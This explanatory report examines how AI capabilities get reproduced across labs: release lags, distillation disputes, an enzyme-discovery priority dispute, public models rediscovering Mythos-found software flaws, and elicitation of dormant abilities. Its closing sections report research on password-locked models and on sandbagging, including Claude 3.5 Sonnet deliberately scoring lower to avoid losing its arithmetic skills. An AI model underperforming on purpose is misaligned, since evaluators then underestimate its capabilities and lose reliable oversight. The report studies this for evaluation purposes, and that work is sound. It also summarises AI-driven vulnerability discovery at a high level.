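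The best evidence on how far a group can get from a bare outline comes from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict protein shapes far more accurately than any earlier method, but it described the design only in general terms. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, and its paper appeared on the same day as DeepMind's full description. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half as much computing. So the outline and the news of success were enough for the team to reproduce most of the improvement. It is unknown how much the team would have achieved without them.

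### Are the lags getting shorter?

| Capability | First group | Next group | Lag from announcement | What the next group had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's largest version | OpenAI, February 2019 | Brown students, August 2019 | 6 months | Paper, smaller versions, others' code |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | DeepMind, December 2020 | 7 months | Paper |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | Meta, May 2022 | 23 months | Paper, published methods, free software |
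| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold team, July 2021 | About 7 months, with lower accuracy | Outline of the design |
| o1 | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4 months | News, a few hints, its own earlier work |
| 32-step network attack | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2026 | Under 1 month | Probably nothing in time to use |

Without Meta, the lags stay at six or seven months through AlphaFold 2, then drop to four months and finally to under one month. But the second groups in the table are too different from each other for this to show a trend. They include two students, a rich rival and a company that had to wait for cheaper chips. The GPT-5.5 lag is short because two companies of similar strength were working on the same thing, and such near ties also happened long before AI.

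It is fairer to compare how long it took each time for a model of similar ability to become available for download. This took 6 months for GPT-2 and about 23 for GPT-3, although researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights of the GPT-3 equivalent. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* says that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4 (March 2023), while a capable open reasoning model followed the o1 preview after four months. The latest of these four lags is the shortest, but that would happen one time in four if their order were random. A fifth lag has not yet ended, since GLM-5.2 was far from finishing the 32-step attack when AISI tested it that summer.

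The averages also fit a lag of several months with no clear trend about as well as a shrinking one. AISI's figures for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four. Epoch AI's October figure for hacking, based on a different set of tests, was 6 to 7 months, at the upper end of AISI's later range. Epoch AI also found that the lag of Chinese models behind American ones had varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023, so a change of a month or two could easily be noise.

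Longer secrecy could also make lags look shorter. If a developer keeps a finished model secret for six months and a rival matches it eight months after completion, the public sees a lag of only two months. Someone comparing announcement dates would mistake the first developer's longer secrecy for faster work by the rival.

A model's general scores reveal little about whether it has matched another model at a particular dangerous capability. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match models such as Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found it less capable than Opus 4.8 at hacking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. The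 Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI then tested K3 together and found it well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests cover different skills.

Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. R1 may have matched o1 less closely than its benchmark scores suggested. It beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, though they make the claim to praise newer open-weight models, which they think can do much of the coding work that companies pay for.

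Tests can also make open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' full capabilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker also needs only a model good enough for the job, even if better ones exist. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which it had placed 6 to 7 months behind on hacking, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

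## How can a rediscovery be told from a leak, a copy or a memory?

Dates show which group finished second, but not whether it had help. If DeepSeek worked out the method behind R1 by itself, other companies with similar models probably could have too, and OpenAI gained little by hiding how o1 worked. If DeepSeek learned it from the outputs of OpenAI's models, controlling those outputs more tightly might have gained OpenAI more time.

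A match between two correct results is weak evidence of copying, since any two groups who get the right answer will agree. Shared mistakes and shared arbitrary choices are much stronger evidence. In 2024 three students in California released Llama3-V, a model that interprets images. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing noticed that it could read characters on ancient bamboo slips, as their own model could, and that it made the same mistakes. The Tsinghua researchers had labelled the slips themselves and never published the data. Two of the students apologised and withdrew the model. The Tsinghua model was free to download, so the students had copied it without credit rather than stolen a secret, but the same reasoning applies to secret work. If an independent group has a 1 in 20 chance of making each of three unrelated odd choices, its chance of making all three is 1 in 8,000.

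### The traces each route leaves

| Route | Evidence that would reveal it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or documents | Download logs, copied files, nearly identical weights | Both groups started from the same open-weight model |
| Staff moving between companies | Hiring dates, and success without the usual failed trials | The new employer had already started the work |
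| Distillation | Many similar queries from linked accounts, and the first model's quirks in the second | The second model picked up AI-written text from the web |
| Hints in public statements | A change of budget or plan soon after an announcement | The project was about to start anyway |
| Contamination | The answer in the training data or prompt, or much worse results on problems newer than the data | The newer problems are harder |

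Even a company with good logs may report no theft because nobody has checked them. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems. He had uploaded more than a thousand files to a personal account over about a year. Google searched his network activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

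Knowledge that moves with people is harder to trace, because they can carry it without taking any documents. The best evidence is probably in the new employer's records. A team working alone usually has records of failed experiments, so it would be suspicious if a team went straight to an unusual setting that happened to be right.

Contamination is often easier to test, because problems have publication dates. In 2023 the engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent easy ones. Such a sharp drop is hard to explain unless the model had seen the older problems or their solutions.

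### The distillation dispute

In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected DeepSeek had carried out. Microsoft's security researchers had reportedly noticed people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in autumn 2024. OpenAI published no logs. In February 2026 it repeated the accusation in a memo to a congressional committee, adding that DeepSeek staff had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from.

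DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers could also explain why an earlier DeepSeek model sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which many people had taken as a sign of distillation.

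In February 2026, Anthropic made more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

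The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Other critics complained that AI companies had themselves trained on other people's writing without permission, and Fortune (2026) questioned where "industry standard practice begins". Anthropic accepts distillation as legitimate when a company uses it on its own models, but objects to competitors who break its terms of service.

Anthropic's evidence, if accurate, strongly indicates who ran the accounts. Ordinary customers rarely send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt through hundreds of coordinated accounts. But outsiders can't check the evidence, because the post describes the logs without publishing them and reproduces only an approximation of one prompt. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and the post argues for restricting chip exports to China.

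The evidence is much weaker on how much the companies' progress depended on Claude. Anthropic says it depended on American models "in significant part", but doesn't compare models trained with and without Claude's outputs. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models, so 150,000 exchanges could have helped with particular skills but could hardly account for everything its models can do. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could more plausibly have helped across many skills. Anthropic also gives no dates for DeepSeek's exchanges, so they can't show whether DeepSeek found R1's method independently.

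### Google's co-scientist and an unpublished mechanism

When an AI system makes a finding that someone else already had, it may have had help from its training data or its prompt. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several copies of a language model to propose, criticise and rank scientific hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested it on a question whose answer his group had found but not published.

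The question concerned phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and stretches of DNA that use phages to spread. Some of these stretches make their own protein shells but not the tails that the shells need to attach to a bacterium. A phage's tail normally works on only a few kinds of bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same DNA turned up in many species. Penadés's group had found that the shells can leave a cell without tails and pick up tails from various phages outside it, which lets the DNA enter different species.

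The researchers gave the system about a page of background, with references to earlier work, and asked how the DNA had spread so widely. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the shells use tails from a wide range of phages. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. He told the BBC that the system's other four suggestions also made sense, and that one was new to his group.

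New Scientist soon reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same group, whose title said that these stretches of DNA steal phage tails to spread. At the time, the group believed that the DNA took tails only from phages in the same cell. The system may have reached the right answer because it missed or ignored this assumption, which had held the researchers back. Penadés agreed that the pieces had already been published and said the system had put them together.

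This was an informed reproduction, even though nobody gave the system the answer, because it had the first finders' earlier work and a question they had picked. People who know the answer can also unintentionally give it away through the background facts they choose. A stricter test would have someone who did not know the answer write the background page. It would also report every unpublished finding the researchers tested the system on, so readers could see how often it failed.

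The case still matters for withheld capabilities. The group had worked on the problem for years, and its published papers contained most of what an outsider needed. Keeping the last step secret gives little protection if a machine can supply it in two days, although someone still has to ask it the right question.

### Erdős problems that someone had already solved

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, runs a website that catalogues the more than a thousand problems Paul Erdős left. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom replied that this was a serious misrepresentation. His site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, even if one existed. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that solved the ten problems, and Weil deleted his post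 after Bloom's reply.

The mistake came from people who treated one man's catalogue as a complete record of what mathematicians knew. Nobody had hidden these solutions, and GPT-5's output had not presented them as new inventions. The search was still useful, since some of the papers were obscure and one was in German.

A model can solve a problem that already has a solution without having retrieved the old one. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 produced a proof for another problem on Bloom's list, and readers then noticed that the result followed from two much older theorems. The older argument was quite different from the model's, which is decent evidence that the model had not just remembered it. By 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that AI agents were solving several long-standing Erdős problems a month. Each claimed solution needs a literature search afterwards, which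 the models have at least made easier.

### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

A literature search would not have been enough in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a biological discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, found in the DNA of certain large phages, consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing, but nobody yet knows what it does. As Goel (2026) points out in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, the enzyme was already known, so the claimed discovery was the arrangement around it.

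*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search, in which agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for scientists to review. While reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats and checked the literature.

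Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he found the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the systems. Reporters reviewed his messages and other records, which seemed to support his account. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about the work.

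Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. In autumn 2025, however, it had changed its consumer terms to allow training on the chats of individual users who left the training setting on. Outsiders would therefore need the company's training records, not just its terms, to check whether it had trained on user transcripts.

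Mestre found it suspicious that the agents located such rare systems so quickly, and that they used the same 2022 experiment as his group to check whether the phages made RNA from the repeats. The experiment was already public, so two groups could easily have chosen it independently. Anthropic also ran many sessions, which makes the speed less surprising.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues offer evidence for Anthropic's side in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They report that the session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats in the DNA itself, and that they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence of how Claude spotted the pattern, but weaker evidence of why it was looking there or why it thought the pattern worth reporting. A model influenced by something in its training would not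 necessarily write that down. A useful check would be to put similar repeats beside unrelated genes and see whether the model flags them as often.

Information could also have reached the agents by routes other than private chats. A company that Mestre advised filed a patent application covering the enzymes in 2023, and such applications normally become public after 18 months. The application was therefore probably online before Anthropic formed its biology group in spring 2026, though it may not have mentioned the repeats. Anthropic's scientists also gave the agents five example enzymes and have not described their exact prompts. Mestre told CNN, in an article that Scripps News carried as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he could not show that Anthropic took his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge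 and human direction than Anthropic suggested in its announcement.

That seems the more likely explanation on the public evidence, although coincidence is also quite possible. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* likewise reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished work. Copying is much more doubtful than the existence of earlier work. Several specialists had apparently known about these systems for years, and neither the agents nor Anthropic's scientists learned this before the announcement.

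### Searchers who use the same model

Two people who have had no contact may still not be independent if both ask the same model. Some things are easy to find with that model and others are nearly impossible, whoever is using it. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each searcher finds 100 of them. Independent searchers each have a 10% chance of finding any given flaw. Searchers who share a model each have a 50% chance of finding any one of 200 flaws, and no chance of finding the other 800.

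| | Independent searchers | Searchers who share a model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws each one finds | 100 | 100 |
| Flaws that two searchers both find | 10 | 50 |
| Flaws that at least one of ten searchers finds | 651 | 200 |

So a person who finds a flaw with a popular model should worry more that an attacker using the same model has found it too. In this example, the chance is 50% instead of 10%. But if ten people search with that model and find nothing, that is little reassurance that a different model or a patient human would also find nothing.

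Real searchers fall between these extremes because they use different prompts and tools and run the model for different lengths of time. Some of this variety appeared in the invalid bug reports to Samba, which a maintainer noticed were all wrong in different ways.

Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. Models learn from much of the same text, and distillation can pass one model's tendencies to another.

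Humans have a milder version of the problem. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their faults had been independent, because some parts of the task were hard for everyone.

Shared models also weaken the evidence from shared mistakes. The bamboo-slip errors were convincing because an independent group would have been unlikely to make them. If two groups use the same model to label their data, they may make identical errors without seeing each other's work.

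### A working test of independence

The following steps would settle some cases:

1. State exactly what both parties are supposed to have found, and locate each one's earliest dated record of it.
2. For each route, find the first date on which it could have carried the result to the second party. This might be the date of a publication, a public hint, a new hire or an upload to an AI service.
3. If the second party's record is older than all of these dates, treat the finding as independent.
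4. If it is not, check access logs for contact, and check the second party's working records for failed attempts and partial results that show how it got there.
5. If an AI model made the finding, repeat the search without web access, using a model whose training data ended before any route opened.

The dates have to come from a source the parties could not easily alter, such as a court filing, a third party's server or a published hash (a short digital fingerprint of a file).

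In the enzyme dispute, the third step can't clear Anthropic, because Mestre gave Claude his drafts before the company's search. Investigators would need to know when Mythos 5's training data ended, which chats it included, what the prompts contained and which pages the agents opened. If an older model given the same brief found the repeats, that would show they could be found without Mestre's drafts. Failure would prove little, since older models are usually weaker.

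Training cut-offs are also less precise than they sound. A developer may stop collecting web pages but continue training on other material for many months. Pages collected before the cut-off can describe unpublished work second-hand, and a model with a search tool can read material published after it.

Access logs have a different weakness: the party under suspicion often controls them. An outside auditor could read them without publishing customers' chats or company secrets, but a log can't record a remark over dinner. People also forget where they heard an idea and later sincerely believe it was their own.

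Engineers have sometimes tried to guarantee independence in advance. In the 1980s the American company Phoenix Technologies wanted to reproduce the basic control program of IBM's personal computer without copying it. One team studied IBM's program and wrote a specification, and a programmer who had never seen IBM's code wrote a new program from the specification. This was a good defence against a charge of copying the code, but by the standard used here the new program was still an informed reproduction, because the specification came from IBM's working product.

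Once a developer announces a capability, every competitor knows it exists, and few later results can pass the third step. Many cases will remain undecided, so a rediscovery rate should be reported as a range. If 20 capabilities each have a second finder, and records show that 6 of those finders worked independently and 5 had help, the other 9 could have done either. The share of independent rediscoveries is then between 30% and 75%.

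## What can released AI models already do that nobody has drawn out of them?

A group that wants to match an announced capability may not need to steal it or train a new model, because a model it already has may be good enough. The group can't look up whether the model has the capability, because a model's weights contain no index of its abilities, and there are too many prompts to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Testers have to guess which prompts will work, and ordinary users have sometimes guessed better than the developer.

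### How game players found step-by-step prompting

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types. In July 2020, weeks after OpenAI began giving outsiders access to GPT-3, the game offered the model to paying players. GPT-3 usually got arithmetic word problems wrong. That summer, players posting on Twitter and the message board 4chan showed that it did better when they asked a character in the story to solve the problem and explain each step.

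This works because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each fragment of text it writes. To answer 17 × 24 at once, it has to fit all the work into very few fragments. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add them. Much of GPT-3's training text gives answers without the working, so its most likely continuation was a bare answer, which was often wrong.

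The players found step-by-step prompting within weeks, about 18 months before a widely read paper described it. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell described such prompts for GPT-3 in a paper of February 2021. People often date the technique to 2022. In January of that year, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google named it chain-of-thought prompting. In May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 18% to 79% on one set of arithmetic problems.

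The players' posts don't show how reliably it worked in 2020, since people tend to post successes. The jump to 79% doesn't show this either, because Kojima's group measured it on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further. The original GPT-3 improved much less.

### What methods applied after training are worth

Step-by-step prompting is one of many ways to improve a model after its main training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed others, including tools such as web browsers, software that lets a model work through a long task, and methods for picking the best of several answers. To compare gains on different tests, they estimated how much extra computation during training would have produced the same improvement.

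Suppose a test score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A method that adds d points then raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(d/b). If b is 10 and d is 7, that is about a fivefold increase.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the methods improved a model as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Any further training a method required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers were then increasing the compute for their largest models four- or fivefold a year, so one good method could improve an old model about as much as a year's growth in compute.

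These estimates probably overstate the typical gain, because they come from published results and researchers tend to publish methods that worked, on tasks that suited them. Gains also depend on the task. A calculator, for example, helps much more with arithmetic than with essays. Two methods that each give a fivefold gain give a 25-fold gain together only if their score improvements add in full, and these often overlap. Developers have also since built some of these methods into their models. Reasoning models such as o1 write out their steps without a special prompt, so users gain less from asking them to.

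### Could earlier models have found the Mythos flaws?

The best recent test of dormant capability began in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in a similar system, FreeBSD. They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, earlier general-purpose models might have had some of the same skill before anyone tested them on this code.

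In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models, most of them small and cheap, only the functions, or short blocks of code, that contained the two flaws. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, but only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw. Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws, and he argues that such a system matters more than the model inside it. He acknowledges that his prompts contained hints and that the models would do no better, and perhaps much worse, if they had to search a whole program.

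Choosing the function for the model removes most of the search. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) supplied only the file or files, about 500 to 4,500 lines. They tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos and gave each model three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a model they call Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 of 18, and Kimi K2 in none. No model found the OpenBSD flaw.

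The middle score may be mislabeled. The methods section gives the model's identifier as claude-opus-4-20250514, which looks like Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. If David and Gervais tested that model, which is about a year older than Opus 4.7, their result shows little about what public models could do in spring 2026.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a similar test of five public models, using a simple prompt to find the vulnerability in a file. None fully described either flaw in eight tries. Semgrep concludes that no model found the flaws correctly, but its table shows that GPT-5.4 identified the right FreeBSD function and gave part of the explanation in two runs. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that function in seven of eight runs, but only after naming a different flaw.

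The tests in Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* also started from a chosen file, but the model first divided the file into sections, and a separate copy of the model then examined each one. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw this way in all three runs, after missing it in all eight runs of Semgrep's whole-file test. GPT-5.4 missed it in all three of its runs.

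| What the testers supplied | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The function, with hints (Fort) | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| The function, with a simple request (Semgrep) | Three closed models recognised it in every run | Two models in full, in 1 of 8 runs each |
| The file, which the model split up (Vidoc Security) | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| The file, with one finding allowed (David and Gervais) | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |
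| The file, with a simple request (Semgrep) | 2 of 40 runs in part, none in full | None in full |

Each team used its own models and its own standard for success, so the rows are only roughly comparable. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all sell software for finding flaws. Still, the contrast for Opus 4.6 is hard to explain except by differences in elicitation. Someone who had seen only Semgrep's whole-file result would have concluded that the model could not find the OpenBSD flaw.

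Niels Provos committed the code containing that flaw in 1998. In an account republished by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, he describes how a public Claude model identified the flaw by reading the code. He had pointed the model at the right code, and he had to steer a second model to confirm the flaw on a running system.

### How much searching the testers paid for

A model that fails to find a flaw in three runs may still find it if it is run many more times. If it has a 0.3% chance of finding the flaw in each run, its chance of finding it at least once is less than 1% in three runs but 95% in a thousand.

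Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues first asked the model to rank files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, then assigned each copy of the model to a different file. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

By contrast, David and Gervais spent about $3.40 per attempt on GPT-5.5. They limited each stage to 15 minutes and each worker to one finding, so an attempt failed if the model reported a different real flaw in the file. This happened at least once, when GPT-5.5 reported a flaw that was on their list but belonged to another task. They acknowledge that three attempts are too few to estimate small chances of success.

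Running a model several times finds flaws that a single pass misses. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 published flaws in eight projects, giving them the files to examine in each case. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four passes. On average, a single pass found only 68% of what a model found in four. One pass from each of the four leading models together found about 68 flaws, slightly more than four passes of the best model.

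The ten models tended to find and miss the same flaws, though. With a short briefing on the code, they recovered 54% of the flaws on average. All ten found 21 of the flaws, and all ten missed 11. If every flaw had been equally hard and the models' results independent, we would expect fewer than one of each. Eighteen of the 21 were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 were in C, the language of most operating systems. The median model recovered 31% of the C flaws, so searching for old flaws in OpenBSD is much harder than one would expect from the headline figure of 65.

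The 95 flaws are also a favourable sample, because AISLE's own AI system had found them all and everyone who wrote the paper worked for AISLE or had ties to it. The sample leaves out flaws that no AI system has found, so the 68% recovered by the best model cannot be the share of all flaws that cheap models can find.

### False alarms

Finding a flaw is not very useful if the model also reports flaws in sound code. After Fort published his first results, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of 18 on the repaired code.

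The models were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to raise an alarm on the flawed code as on the repaired code. If one function in a thousand is flawed and the models raise alarms at the same rates on other code, only about 1.5 alarms in a thousand point to a real flaw. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer alarms than repaired code, which closely resembles the flawed version. Even so, the perfect score on the flawed code greatly exaggerates how useful the models would have been to someone who did not know where the flaw was.

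Better software around the model can remove many false alarms. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner in which a model examines one file at a time and then reviews each of its own findings several times. Given the whole FreeBSD file, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired version. The test on the repaired version counted only alarms about this flaw, so it doesn't show how many other alarms the scanner raised.

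Fort also ran the scanner on about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and he examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs that nobody had reported, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still undecided when he wrote. The model time for all this work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost under $100. So a cheap model can read all the code, and the difficulty is deciding which findings deserve a person's time, because a serious flaw that the scanner ranked 200th would have gone unread.

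Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging how serious a flaw was. This is probably partly because it can often write a working exploit, which proves that the flaw is real.

### Answers the models might have remembered

Once a flaw is public, a model may have seen it in training. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos on unknown flaws partly to avoid this contamination. Simecek and colleagues used public flaws and could not rule it out.

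Some models were released too early to have memorised Anthropic's account of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120b, for example, in August 2025, months before anyone published the flaws. Memorising that account also can't explain the discovery of the unreported bugs in FreeBSD, or of an 18-year-old flaw that Provos found in a widely used software library with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model. He says the model searched without his help, though he used a stronger model to judge how serious the flaw was.

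Everyone who tried to repeat Anthropic's finds chose the file or function after reading about the finds, so the reproductions relied on knowing where to look, even when the model had no memory of the answer. A person in 2025 would have had no reason to pick those files out of tens of thousands.

### What was within reach before April 2026

Models that anyone could already download could very probably have found the FreeBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 could probably have found the OpenBSD flaw, but only if a team divided up the work well or searched for a long time. Some flaws may have been too hard for any of these models to find. Every model that David and Gervais tried failed to find a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program for processing video, and Vidoc got only partial answers with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

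A few specialists were already using public models to find flaws, so the skill wasn't quite dormant. AISLE had been doing this since mid-2025 and claims more than 180 confirmed flaws by April 2026. But the specialists had not reported these particular flaws. This is also how a flaw could go unreported for decades even though existing tools could find it, and why so many people could send in duplicate reports once they started looking.

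Epoch AI likewise found it unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because Anthropic's partners also began spending far more on the search. Other AI tools had already examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, when Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos 15th of 17, behind an open-weight model, by the share of one class of web flaw that it found. However, Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the rest.

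Opus 4.6 was much worse than Mythos at writing exploits in Anthropic's test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, where it produced two working exploits and Mythos produced 181. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* adds that this was out of 250 trials, that each trial began from a crash someone had already found, and that Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's defences. These conditions make the test easier than a real attack, but they don't explain the ninetyfold difference. Elicitation may explain some of it, since an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance.

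### When a failed test is good evidence

A failure to draw out a dangerous capability is more reassuring if the testers were likely to succeed when the model had it. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the model has the capability. If they would draw it out 60% of the time when present, a failure lowers the chance only to 15%, since 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 0.146. If they would succeed 95% of the time, a failure lowers it to 2%. Testers rarely know which of these success rates is closer to their own.

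One way to investigate this is for researchers to hide a known ability in a model and see whether they can recover it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models that could do tasks such as mathematics and programming to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

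Training on a few good worked examples was often enough to recover the locked ability fully. The same training could also restore abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. When they had no worked examples and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked, but less reliably. These results suggest that testers who can train a model can often recover its hidden abilities, and that an ability hidden in downloadable weights may not stay hidden.

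The result is harder to apply to the most worrying capabilities. If a model can do something that no human can, nobody can write the worked examples. Reinforcement learning, as in DeepSeek's method, also needs some successes to reward. The locks in the experiment came from a short period of extra training on fairly small models, and an ability that is dormant for other reasons might be harder to draw out.

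### Models that underperform on purpose

A model can also do badly on a test because of what the prompt tells it about the consequences of doing well. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a goal that depended on mathematics. They let it read that a high score on an arithmetic test would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The researchers staged the situation to see whether this could happen, so the result doesn't show how often models underperform in ordinary tests.

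Sandbagging is difficult to detect from outside. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues at AISI, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell which. Training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too. An improvement after training therefore shows that the first score was too low, but not why. The higher score is the relevant one for estimating what the model could do in the wrong hands.

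Capabilities would be harder to draw out of a model that deliberately avoided succeeding during reinforcement learning, because its developers would have no good attempts to reward. Worked examples would help, since the developers could train the model to copy them.

### Setting an upper limit

The most direct way to estimate the worst case is to imitate an attacker. Before releasing the GPT-OSS models, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields.

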